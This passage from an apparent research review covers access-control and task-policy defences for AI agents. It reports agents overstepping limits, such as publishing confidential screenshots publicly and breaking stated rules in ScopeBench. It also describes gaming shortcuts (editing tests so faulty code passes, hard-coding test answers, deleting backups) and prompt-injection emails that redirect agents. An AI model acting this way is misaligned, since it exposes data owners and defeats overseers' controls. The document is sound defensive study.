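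To investigate, an auditor builds a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning. Each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward, which here measures how well the action serves one chosen purpose. The best achievable value of a state s is

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ t(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, t is the probability of moving to state s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum runs over all possible next states. An action can be for the purpose only if it achieves this maximum. It must also not be redundant, meaning that the same plan would have served the purpose less well without it.

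In the example, a diagnosis is worth 12. The X-ray is clear enough to diagnose at once in 90% of cases. In the others, the physician needs the practice's analysis, which succeeds 80% of the time. With γ set at 0.9 for illustration, the values are:

| X-ray | Value without a referral | Value with a referral | Can the referral be for treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | No |
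| Unclear | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | Yes |

Referring an unclear X-ray counts as being for treatment even in the 20% of cases where the analysis fails, because the definition depends on the plan rather than the outcome.

The auditor then compares the log with everything that a person pursuing only the permitted purpose might have done. What follows depends on the type of rule:

| Rule | The log does not fit the named purpose | The log fits it |
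|---|---|---|
| Only for treatment | The physician broke the rule | Inconclusive |
| Not for profit | The physician obeyed the rule | Inconclusive |

A referral after a clear X-ray therefore proves a violation of the first rule, but one after an unclear X-ray proves nothing, because a physician who earned 9 from each referral would have made it too. That physician has what Tschantz and colleagues call "tenable deniability".

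They add that the physician's entire strategy could be the same for both purposes, but this is false with their numbers, because a physician who cared only about profit would refer the clear X-rays too. An auditor who saw enough patients could often tell the two purposes apart. This is easier with an agent, because a company can rerun it under changed conditions. If the agent stops creating public repositories once its tool can attach images, it was probably trying to reach the reviewers.

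The definition also matches ordinary usage fairly well. The researchers asked 187 people about a hospital whose rule is to share records with specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the worker had broken it. The scenarios mentioned plans explicitly, which may have pushed people towards these answers.

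Under this definition, however, the PixelLeak agent could leak data without breaking a rule about purpose. Suppose a company allows agents to use screenshots only for code review. The agent uploaded them to a public repository as part of a plan for code review, and without the upload the reviewers would have seen broken images. A checker with perfect knowledge of the agent's purpose would have allowed the upload, unless its model also included the harm of exposing the data. This is likely to be common with shortcuts, because an agent that takes one is usually still working towards the user's goal.

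After GitHub's later update, attaching an image to the pull request takes fewer steps than setting up a public repository, so in this model public hosting delays the reward and no longer fits the purpose. The rule and the upload are the same as before, but the alternatives are different, and a label on the image contains no information about them.

To use this method, an auditor has to supply the possible actions, their likely results and a score for each purpose, which is difficult for an agent with a shell. In the researchers' tests on a small laptop, one audit took up to 27 seconds with 1,088 states and up to 70 minutes with 16,250. The researchers suggest doing the analysis in advance and turning it into a simple procedure. For example, they calculated when a physician may read the record of a patient who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to need care. Reading it would have to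 improve that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as general study would improve everyone's. A hospital could therefore forbid such reading unless the physician has reason to expect the patient. A company could derive rules for its agents the same way, and a flow checker could then enforce some of them without a model of purpose.

### Attaching purposes to data

Purpose-based access control takes a more direct approach. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, attach intended purposes to each piece of data and compare them with the purpose of each request. The purposes form a tree, in which "marketing", for instance, includes "third-party marketing". Each item has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones:

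permitted = (allowed purposes and everything below them) − (prohibited purposes and everything above or below them)

If a customer allows general use of their data but prohibits third-party marketing, the system permits a request to use the data for administration. It refuses a request to use it for marketing in general, because that could include third-party marketing.

A label could also list the purposes for which data may be used. If billing records are for billing and support, and usage logs are for support and analysis, then a report that combines them is for support only. Readers sets combine by the same intersection, so a lattice can carry permitted purposes too. Tschantz and colleagues describe an earlier system by Hayati and Abadi that does something similar in Jif, a version of Java with flow labels. Programmers label each input and each piece of code with purposes, and the compiler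 rejects flows where the purposes don't match. That works when different code serves different purposes. In an agent, one model writes every tool call, so the call's purpose label has to come from somewhere else.

The harder part is finding the purpose of the request. Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, consider three sources:

- The user can state it, but then the system depends on the user's honesty.
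- An administrator can register each application under a purpose, but a complex application may serve several.
- The system can infer it from the user's job, the application and the time of day, but doing this accurately and quickly is difficult.

They choose the first and also check that the user's role permits the stated purpose. A database query then reads `SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing`.

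If Ann's agent used such a database, the model would have to state the purpose. It could truthfully write `FOR code_review` when it loads the billing screen, and Ann's role would permit that. The database would check the purpose and release the records before the agent chose where to publish the picture. Byun and Li say that they are not concerned with information flow. A purpose label that followed the picture would allow another check at the upload, but the PixelLeak agent could truthfully state the same purpose there.

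Later researchers tried to define purposes more precisely. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (De Masellis, Ghidini and Ranise, 2015) criticises earlier proposals for leaving the meaning of a purpose ambiguous or for not enforcing it while the system runs. The paper uses temporal logic, a language for rules about the order of events. These rules can draw on much more history than a label does, but the argument from the two premises still applies when two histories match.

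### Contextual integrity

Some theories of privacy give purpose a smaller role. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that a flow of information is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting, such as health care or friendship. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, also by Nissenbaum, lists five features that these norms refer to. The table applies them to Ann's agent attaching the billing screenshot to the pull request, where Carl can see it.

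| Feature | In this case | Does a readers set include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ann's agent | No |
| Recipient | Carl | Yes |
| Subject, the person or company the data is about | The client | No |
| Type of information | Billing records | No |
| Transmission principle, the terms of the transfer | In confidence, to staff who handle the account | No |

Whoever writes a readers set may consider all five parameters of contextual integrity, but the checker receives only the resulting list. Contextual integrity specifies each parameter separately, so a norm could let Carl see the bill only while he handles the client's account. For a readers set to do the same, someone would have to update it each time Carl's job changed.

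Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into logic, so that a computer can check some norms. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe how the norms combine. A positive norm permits a flow under some condition, and a negative norm forbids it unless a condition holds. A flow is acceptable if

(at least one positive norm permits it) and (every applicable negative norm is satisfied)

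Under HIPAA, a hospital may disclose health information for treatment, but with few exceptions it needs the patient's authorisation to disclose psychotherapy notes. Norms can also refer to the past, such as whether a customer has opted out, or to the future. A hospital that could not offer a patient in a coma the chance to opt out must do so later, and a check before the tool call can't confirm that it will.

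The system needs each person's current role, the subject and type of each item, a log of events and a formal version of the norms. An agent's software has some of this information, but rarely the subject of a screenshot. Even complete records would leave some conditions undecided. Datta and colleagues class purposes and beliefs as subjective, meaning that they have no mechanical form. Their algorithm marks such conditions as unknown, checks the rest of the policy and leaves a shorter policy for a human auditor. Contextual integrity therefore reduces the number of cases that depend on purpose, but a person still has to judge the ones that remain.

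### The case for ignoring motives

For confidentiality, the agent's intent may not matter much. If the billing records become public, the client is equally exposed whether the agent wanted to help a reviewer, misread a request or obeyed an attacker, so a rule against that flow doesn't need to consider why the agent acted. On PixelLeak, the readers check gives the right answer, while the rule about code review gives the wrong one.

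Because the checker ignores the model's reasons, nobody can persuade it to allow a disclosure. Shim and colleagues argue that when a model judges a disclosure from a conversation that an adversary controls, "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". They are concerned with manipulation by outsiders, but an agent can also produce a persuasive bad argument on its own. In Glow's laboratory, a second model that read the agent's case for public hosting might well have agreed with it, whereas a comparison of two lists of readers would have given the same answer whatever the agent argued.

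This leads to some wrong refusals, like Monday's, when Ann really did want to publish. Most companies should accept that, since a wrong refusal only means a question for Ann, while nobody can recall a published image. Tschantz and colleagues are similarly relaxed about people whose actions fit the permitted purpose, since at worst those people do the right things for the wrong reasons.

Motive still matters after an incident, because knowing why an agent published a screenshot helps a company decide whether to fix a tool, rewrite an instruction or stop using the model. The company can investigate the motive using logs and repeated runs, and the check at the sink does not need to depend on what it finds.

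This defence of labels works only when the harm is a flow that the policy forbids. Some shortcuts do their damage without one.

### Too much data for a permitted reader

Suppose Ann asks her agent to tell Ben whether a client has paid invoice 88. Ben may read all billing records. The agent replies "yes" and attaches the client's complete payment history, because that was the file it had open. The readers check passes. It would also pass if Ben had asked for the history to settle a dispute, and the label, destination and tool calls would be the same.

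Shim and colleagues observe that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who is asking, why, and their relationship to the data's owner. They cite several studies in which agents overshared during routine tasks. A readers set covers only part of the first condition, since it records that Ben is allowed to see the history but not whether he needs to.

The planning definition works better here than on PixelLeak. Ben still gets his answer if the agent leaves out the attachment, so the attachment is redundant and can't be for the purpose of answering him. Tschantz and colleagues relate this to work on minimal disclosure, which requires a system to use only as much information as the purpose needs. To apply this test, the checker needs Ben's question. A company can get part of the benefit from typed answers. If Ann's agent may return only yes or no from the billing system, it can't attach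 the history, but it can't help Ben with the dispute either.

### Shortcuts with no forbidden flow

Other shortcuts don't give anyone new access to data, so confidentiality labels don't restrict them. An agent that runs out of disk space might delete the only backup of the billing records, and one that can't make a test pass might change the test.

Integrity labels protect files only partially. They can stop untrusted data from influencing a protected file, so an agent that has read a stranger's bug report may be unable to edit the tests. But when an agent takes a shortcut on its own, its context may contain only trusted data, as in PixelLeak, and the label check allows the edit. A stricter policy could treat everything the model writes as less trusted than the protected files, so a person would have to endorse each change to them.

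| Shortcut | Readers check | Trust check in a trusted context | Model output counts as untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload an internal screenshot to a public repository | Refuse | Allow | Ask |
| Send Ben the client's complete payment history | Allow | Allow | Ask, if the policy covers messages |
| Delete the only backup to free disk space | Allow | Allow | Ask, if the policy covers deletion |
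| Change a test so that faulty code passes | Allow | Allow | Ask, if the tests are protected |
| Write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer | Allow | Allow | Allow, unless all code needs approval |

The setup in the last column catches more, but only because a person has to approve most of the agent's work. A coding agent has to write code, so a company that required approval for every edit would get little use from it.

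Rules about what the agent has already done can help with some of these shortcuts. A company could block any deletion unless the agent has first made another copy and checked it. The company can then protect the backup without knowing the agent's motive, just as the readers check protects the screenshot. This works because the company can state in advance what makes a deletion safe.

Tests are harder to protect this way. Suppose a billing test expects a total of £10.01 and the program returns £10.02. The agent changes the expected total to £10.02, and the test passes. If Ann asked for a new rounding rule, the old test was out of date and the agent has done its job. If she asked the agent to fix a rounding error, the agent has hidden the error instead of fixing it. The two cases can have the same file, labels, edit and earlier tool calls, and differ only in the wording of Ann's request.

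## Deriving a policy from the user's task

A checker that could use Ann's request could let her agent edit the billing test for a new rounding rule but not for a bug fix. Several systems draw such distinctions by turning the request into rules before the agent reads anything risky. They typically work in three steps:

1. The user's request goes to a model that has read no untrusted data, or to a fixed template.
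2. The model or template produces a policy, which lists the tools the agent may call for this task and limits their inputs, for example to certain recipients.
3. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the policy.

The third step doesn't use a model, so text planted in an email cannot make the checker allow an exception. The protection therefore depends on whether the policy is correct.

### A policy for one request

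*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype for an agent that manages files and email on a Linux computer. Its policy model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation and whatever the developer has marked as trusted, such as file names and email addresses. It does not receive the contents of emails. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, a text pattern that the inputs must match, and a reason in plain English.

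In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, only to addresses at work.com, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting email, because the task doesn't require it. When the agent proposes a forbidden call, Conseca returns the reason, and the agent can try something else.

The researchers ran 20 tasks five times each. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers then planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent obeyed even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked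 the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The policies therefore adapted to the request, although a single planted email is a very small test.

Text patterns can also be looser than they look. One that searches for "@work.com" anywhere in an address will accept eve@work.com.example.net.

### The screenshot request as a policy

Suppose Ann asks her agent to fix the billing screen and show the reviewers before-and-after images on pull request 212. A policy model could write:

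```
allow edit_file        when path is inside "src/billing/"
allow take_screenshot  when screen is "billing"
allow attach_image     when repository is "company/billing"
                       and pull_request is 212
block every other call
```

The agent may attach the images to the private pull request. It may not create a public repository, because no rule allows that. Argos' *Agents, Show Your Work*, a blog post from a company that sells screenshot sharing for agents, lists other workarounds, including release attachments, gists (GitHub's shared snippets) and outside image hosts. Because the policy lists only permitted actions, it blocks these too, without having to name each one as a list of forbidden actions would.

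This example assumes that the agent has separate tools for separate actions. If it has a shell, the policy has to allow a general tool for running commands and check the text of each command. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, which checked only the first part of a compound command against its list of forbidden commands. A company would need to restrict the shell or monitor its effects.

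The example also assumes that `attach_image` exists. Before GitHub's update in September 2026, the policy would have left the agent with no way to deliver the pictures. In that case, the agent should have saved them and asked Ann to add them herself. Progent, a similar system, instead follows a refusal with a default message telling the agent to "try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This is harmless unless the policy has a gap, in which case the message leads the agent to search for it.

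### When the agent asks for a wider policy

Conseca writes its policy before the agent starts, so the policy cannot account for what the agent will find. If Ann asks her agent to do whatever her manager's latest email requests, the tools it needs depend on an email that the policy model is not allowed to read. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change as the agent works. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy model proposes adding the tools for that. An SMT solver, a program that settles precise logical questions, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′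 takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent requires approval for any policy change that would allow something the old policy did not. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if the policy model follows it and proposes adding the email tool, Progent requires approval before the agent can send anything.

The same check would help with shortcuts. When Ann's agent finds that its pull request tool accepts only text, it may try to create a public repository. The policy model would have to propose a new rule to allow this, and Progent would pause for Ann's approval. The developers in PixelLeak apparently never got such a request.

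The solver only compares sets of calls, so an unwise change can pass its check. Suppose the policy lets the agent message anyone on Slack. If planted text then leads the policy model to narrow the recipients to the attacker alone, the change takes effect automatically, because the attacker was already a permitted recipient.

With GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 1.0% against one with Progent. On the ASB benchmark, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. The protected agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected one. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every wider policy to simulate a careless user, so the solver's check did not contribute to the 1.0% result, which measures how well the model writes rules. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. With a human reviewer, none did,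 but the researchers assumed the reviewer would reject any attempt to add a malicious address.

Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so the requests might be rare enough for people to read them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that planted text may lead Progent's update step to relax the rules. The solver makes such a change subject to approval, which helps only if the reviewer notices the problem.

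### Vague requests

A policy can also limit the data an agent receives instead of the tools it uses. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that talks to outsiders such as restaurants and clinics. Before the conversation starts, one model reads the task and selects the personal details needed for it. A second model receives only those details and talks to the outsider. If the outsider asks for anything else, the user can decide whether to share it.

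The researchers tested this with invented user profiles of up to 26 details each. Some outsiders misrepresented the situation, for example by claiming that aliens would attack Earth unless the agent revealed everything. An ordinary agent running Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the private details when outsiders asked plainly and 45% when they used such tricks. AirGapAgent withheld about 97% in both cases. But when asked plainly, it shared only 89% of the details the tasks required, while the ordinary agent shared 99%.

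AirGapAgent did much worse when the task description was vague. In this test, the outsiders did not try to trick the agent. The researchers only replaced full descriptions, such as asking for a film to watch tonight, with the general area, such as recommendations.

| Task | Private details withheld, full description | Private details withheld, general area only |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's appointment | 100% | 100% |
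| Restaurant booking | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Questions before a vaccination | 99.7% | 56.7% |
| Film recommendation | 95.7% | 50.0% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 96.8% | 68.6% |

People often give coding agents equally vague requests. If Ann writes "share the screenshots with the team", the policy model has to guess who is on the team and where to put the images. A template could remove some of the guesswork by requiring every screenshot task to name a pull request. But it would cover only the kinds of request the company had foreseen, so the system should ask the user about the others.

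### When the policy model makes the agent's mistake

The agent in Glow's laboratory concluded that only a new public repository would let the reviewers see the screenshots while keeping other files out of the private repository. A policy model given the same request and the same description of a text-only tool could reach the same conclusion and write `allow create_repository`, with the reviewers' needs as the reason. The checker would enforce that policy correctly, and the screenshots would still leak.

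None of the published tests of Conseca or Progent includes a request like this, so nobody knows how often it would happen. The risk is probably higher when one model does both jobs, as GPT-4o did in Progent's main tests. Shi and colleagues also tried other policy models, and fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded with each one. But those tests measured resistance to attackers, and two different models may still misread a request in the same way.

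Shared mistakes can also go unnoticed in a test's answer key. For AirGapAgent, Gemini Ultra decided which details were appropriate to share, and the researchers checked its answers by hand. One answer they kept lets an assistant tell a recruiter about a job applicant's holiday preferences, because an employer might need them to schedule shifts. The test would not penalize an agent for oversharing in this way.

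A written policy at least gives people something to check before the agent acts. Conseca can show the user the rules and the reasons for them at the start. Ann might well notice a line that allows a public repository, and she could remove it without reviewing every command the agent runs.

Policies can also be too strict. In Conseca's tests, some tasks failed because the policy blocked a step the agent could have done without, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary into it, and the agent didn't find another way. Ann's policy would also be too strict if the fault in the billing screen came from a style file outside `src/billing/`, because the agent couldn't fix it.

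### Rules that developers write

A company can rely less on a policy model by having developers write most of the rules in advance. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a system called CXI that requires separate permission for the choice of tool, the important inputs, the effect of the call and the decision to make it. These permissions apply only to that exact call. For example, an error log may supply the path of the file to repair once trusted code has validated the path, but text in the log cannot determine which tool is used or mark a change as approved.

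CXI is stricter than a trust check because it also requires a trusted source that authorises the specific value. If an agent takes a shortcut by choosing a public repository on its own, the trust check passes, but CXI would refuse the call unless the task's policy permitted a public destination.

In 400 coding runs, no unauthorised action got past CXI. The agent safely completed the task in 231 of them. In 73, its output was not in a usable form. In 61, its proposed change was not authorised, and in 35 the change went ahead but did not complete the task.

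Writing such policies is hard. The study's policies covered 24 sinks with 149 input fields, and an audit found 18 problems, half of them high severity. Some rules, for instance, accepted approval expressed in ordinary language. Santos-Grueiro corrected the problems but warns that policies written by others would still need review.

ELBA, by Zhou and colleagues, expresses rules as types, which programming languages use to describe what a piece of code can return and do. The agent writes a program, and a type checker rejects the program before it runs if its type doesn't match the one the developer specified. In one test, the agent compiled bibliographies and could include only entries from a particular database of publications, which it could sort and filter. It produced no false citations among 925, compared with 19 among 1,002 for an ordinary agent that wrote the entries itself. No attacker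 was involved, so this is some evidence that well-chosen rules can prevent an agent's own errors.

An ELBA agent can give a sub-agent tighter rules than its own but not looser ones. A developer could therefore set the outer limits for all coding tasks, and the main agent could restrict a sub-agent to attaching images to pull request 212. The main agent would still have to choose the right pull request, but a mistake could not let the sub-agent exceed the developer's limits. However, strict limits can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Opus 4.7 completed 10 of 21 ordinary Slack tasks with information flow policies on and 18 without them.

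### Combining task rules with labels

Ann's task policy checks where an image goes but not what it shows. It would let the agent attach the billing screenshot to pull request 212, although Carl can open that page and isn't allowed to see billing records. A readers check would catch this. A system can require both:

allow if (the call is in A(task policy)) and (the destination's readers ⊆ the data's readers set)

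The table applies each check to some of the earlier examples. For calls that send nothing out, the readers check passes.

| Action | Task policy | Readers check | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the billing screenshot to a public repository | Block | Block | Block |
| The same upload, when the task policy wrongly allows it | Allow | Block | Block |
| The same upload, when the screenshot is wrongly labelled public | Block | Allow | Block |
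| Attach the screenshot to pull request 212, where Carl can see it | Allow | Block | Block |
| Delete the only backup to free disk space | Block | Allow | Block |
| Write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The task policy narrows what the agent may do, and the label limits the damage when the policy is wrong. Even if the policy model badly misreads Ann's request, the billing records can reach only Ann, Ben and Dana, provided that their label is correct and the system tracks it. Labels should be based on the data's owner and location, and policy rules on the request. If one model derived both from the request, a single misreading could defeat both checks.

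Requiring both checks will also block more legitimate work than requiring either one alone. Shi and colleagues describe Progent as a complement to systems such as FIDES, but they did not test the two together.

The exception for trusted contexts treats any release as intended if nothing untrusted influenced it. A task policy could also replace this exception with a rule that a release is intended only if the user's request named the destination. That rule would have allowed Ann's public demonstration of the login page on Monday and blocked the workaround on Tuesday.

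### When the user and the data's owner disagree

Ann had the authority to publish the login page. Suppose she now asks her agent to publish the billing screenshot. A policy that follows her request will allow it, but the label on the client's records will forbid it. AirGapAgent avoids this conflict because the user owns the data, but in a company, the person who gives the task often doesn't own it.

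The owner's restriction on who may read the data should override Ann's request. A leak would harm the client, and Ann cannot consent on the client's behalf, so her request can remove readers but not add any. She should decide who may read her own data, such as her calendar, and any data whose owner has left the decision to her, as the company did with the login page. In other cases, the system should ask the owner or someone the owner has authorised, because asking Ann would only confirm what she has already requested.

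Warp, which makes coding agents, already puts a team's decision above the individual request. A team-level setting controls how screenshots appear in pull requests. By default, the pull request contains only links, and opening one requires access to the agent's session. A developer can ask for more screenshots, but the team's setting determines how the agent attaches them.

Progent handles such conflicts by ranking policies. If a company's policy ranks above the user's and forbids a call, neither the user nor the task policy can permit it. But if the company's policy explicitly allows a call, Progent never checks the lower-ranked policies. A company rule that lets all agents read calendars would therefore override Ann's rule against it. For data protection, applying every owner's restrictions together, as intersecting readers sets does, would be safer.

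Giving owners priority causes problems when a label is too strict or the owner is unavailable. Suppose the billing system fails at night and Ann needs to send a log to a supplier's engineer, whom the label excludes. Waiting until morning could harm the client more than the disclosure would. The company can authorise someone on call in advance to approve such releases. Letting an urgent request override the label would be riskier, because an agent under pressure to finish could treat almost any task as urgent.

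## What tests without an attacker show

Most tests of task policies and labels plant an attack and count how often it succeeds. Shortcuts involve no attacker, so evidence about them has to come from agents doing ordinary work. Researchers have run tests without an attacker since 2024, mostly to see whether agents share private data that a task doesn't require.

### Knowing a norm and following it

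*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 493 cases based on the five features of contextual integrity. Each case gives a model a user's request and a record of earlier tool calls, and the model writes the final action. In one, John asks for help with an email to his manager, and his calendar shows a lunch with a recruiter. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly, it usually answered that sharing such facts was wrong. As an agent, it leaked them in 25.7% of cases, and Llama-3-70B did so in 38.7%, even with instructions to protect privacy. Both models are long out of date, so these rates do not describe current models.

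Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Action*, found the same gap a year later. When they repeated the experiment, the model classed the data as sensitive 98.0% of the time but leaked it in 33.1% of cases. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and dealt mainly with finishing the task, much like the reasoning Glow recorded in its laboratory.

PrivacyLens-Live rebuilds 150 of the cases with working Gmail and Notion tools. OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4% of cases in the scripted version and 26.3% in the live one. Failed searches were part of the reason. In one case, the agent was supposed to share a public presentation on industry trends. Its searches turned up a confidential strategic plan but not the presentation, and its reply disclosed the plan. This comes close to a shortcut, because the agent used the private material it had found in place of the material it couldn't find.

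A prompt that made the model list and judge each data flow before acting reduced the live rate to between 5.3% and 8.7%. But the prompt does not ensure that the model acts on its judgement. When DeepSeek-R1 used it in the scripted cases, 36 leaks remained, and 11 of them happened after the model had correctly judged that it should not share the data.

### Extra details in text and clicks

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested data minimisation, the principle that an agent should use private data only if the task needs it. It gave agents 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. Each task came with a chat, email or note that mixed useful information with irrelevant private details. One agent had to comment on a proposed code change, and its comment revealed a colleague's upcoming absence.

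| Model | Tasks with a leak | With a privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% |

The prompt reduced leaks mainly in tasks with Reddit posts. At least one model leaked in 89 of those 96 tasks without the prompt, but in only 18 with it. On GitLab, the setting closest to a coding agent's work, the count fell only from 29 of 48 tasks to 24.

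Zharmagambetov and colleagues also report that all five models they questioned about privacy seemed more careful in their answers than in their actions. However, the table behind this claim appears to show task completion rates instead of privacy scores. With the privacy scores from the main results, the gap remains for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and nearly disappears for GPT-4 Turbo, while both Llama models seem more careful in their actions than in their answers.

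*Capable but Careless* (2026) describes similar leaks by agents that operate several applications, where the agent's output includes more than the task calls for.

An agent can also disclose a fact without writing it down. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents on 180 tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites. In one example, a user who needs glucose test strips has also mentioned a divorce. The agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking a filter for recently divorced customers. In 1,080 runs with GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, every combination of model and agent software overshared.

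The headline finding, that agents disclose five times as much through clicks and navigation as through text, comes from one setup. GPT-4o, using the agent software Browser-Use on Amazon, made 905 explicit disclosures by action and 182 by text. If facts that an observer could infer are included, the totals are 950 and 507, or about two to one. On eBay, the same setup disclosed more by text than by action. The counts include minor details such as a preference for Bluetooth, so they are a poor measure of harm. They do show that a check on outgoing text alone would miss many disclosures. A flow-control system would have to treat a click on an outside website as a sink.

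In a small trial with 13 invented users, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information raised its oversharing rate from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand worked better and raised task success by up to 17.9 percentage points. This supports keeping unneeded data from the planner, at least when something can identify that data in advance.

### Rare leaks add up

An assistant that remembers its user has many chances to reveal the same fact. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models memories of ten invented people, with about 147 facts per person. The models wrote messages for around 45 tasks per person, such as applying for a loan. A fact that one recipient needed could be inappropriate to share with another.

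A fact counts as leaked if the model reveals it even once in a task where it should not. By this measure, GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after 40. When each task ran five times, the figure reached 25.1%. If every message has an independent chance p of revealing a given fact, the chance over n messages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2%, this comes to 8% after 40 messages and 33% after 200, so very rare leaks can produce totals of this size. Over the full test, GPT-4o leaked the least, at 14.8%, but included only 44% of the facts that recipients needed. Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1% and included 57.6%. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because the researchers used it to decide which facts were appropriate.

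Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues published the largest recent test, PrivacyBench, in *PrivacyFlow* (October 2026). It has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences, with new emails, notes and appointments arriving between tasks. Each sensitive fact has an "allow-set", a hidden list of the people who may know it. There is no attacker, but some tasks contain traps, such as having to forward an email that contains a private detail.

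Six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This is roughly what one would expect if the risk of a leak were independent across tasks, since a model that avoids leaks in 89.5% of tasks would complete six in a row without a leak about 51% of the time. A simple privacy instruction changed the share of individual tasks without leaks by at most 3.2 percentage points.

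In a pilot study, the agent OpenClaw leaked data in 87 of 240 steps and completed the task in 67 of those. For example, when asked to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, it told the employee about a covert investigation. A test that measured only task completion would have counted many of these steps as successes.

### Boundaries under pressure to finish

These privacy tests give the agent a safe way to finish, but in the 30 security exercises of *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), the agent must find a secret code that it can reach only by breaking a stated rule. In one exercise, the agent checks whether an ordinary helpdesk user can read a restricted ticket. It may try to open the ticket but may not change who owns it. An internal function lets the agent break this rule by assigning the ticket to itself, and it can then read the code.

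Each model attempted every task both with and without a boundary. When there is a boundary, the agent should stop without the code, so an agent that submits it must have broken the rule. A second model checked the logs of the remaining runs for violations.

| Model | Found the code, no boundary | Stayed within the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
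| Qwen3.6 35B | 67.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 86.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% |

Agents broke the rules in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%. The submitted codes prove 227 of these violations. The second model flagged the rest, but a human expert agreed with only 36 of 50 of its flags, so the model is too strict and the true compliance rates are probably several points higher. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by a forbidden action but did not submit it. Formal rules worked no better overall than a casual request.

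ScopeBench is the best evidence here on pressure to finish, but its agents, unlike those in PixelLeak, had a written rule against the shortcut, which should have made them more careful. They also had no permitted way to succeed, whereas the PixelLeak agents could have handed the pictures to the developer. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat their violation rates as an upper bound for tasks with a permitted route. ScopeBench's exercises resemble hacking competitions, and a model might take rules less seriously in a game. All eight models predate September 2026, so later ones may behave differently.

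*GapLeak* (2026) reports that missing information leads web agents to open more sensitive sources than the task authorises, as the assistant with the missing configuration file did. The leak itself depends on misleading guidance from a website, so the paper only partly tests ordinary work.

### Flow control on ordinary work

The published results for SPILLage, CIMemories and ScopeBench include no flow-control system. PrivacyFlow, the defence that Staab and colleagues tested on PrivacyBench, analyses where data comes from and who would receive it. It raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points. But PrivacyFlow relies on a model to infer who may know each fact, so this result does not test label checks. PrivacyBench would suit such a test, because its allow-sets are much like readers sets. The main difficulty is that an allow-set covers a single fact, while most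 flow-control systems label a whole email or note.

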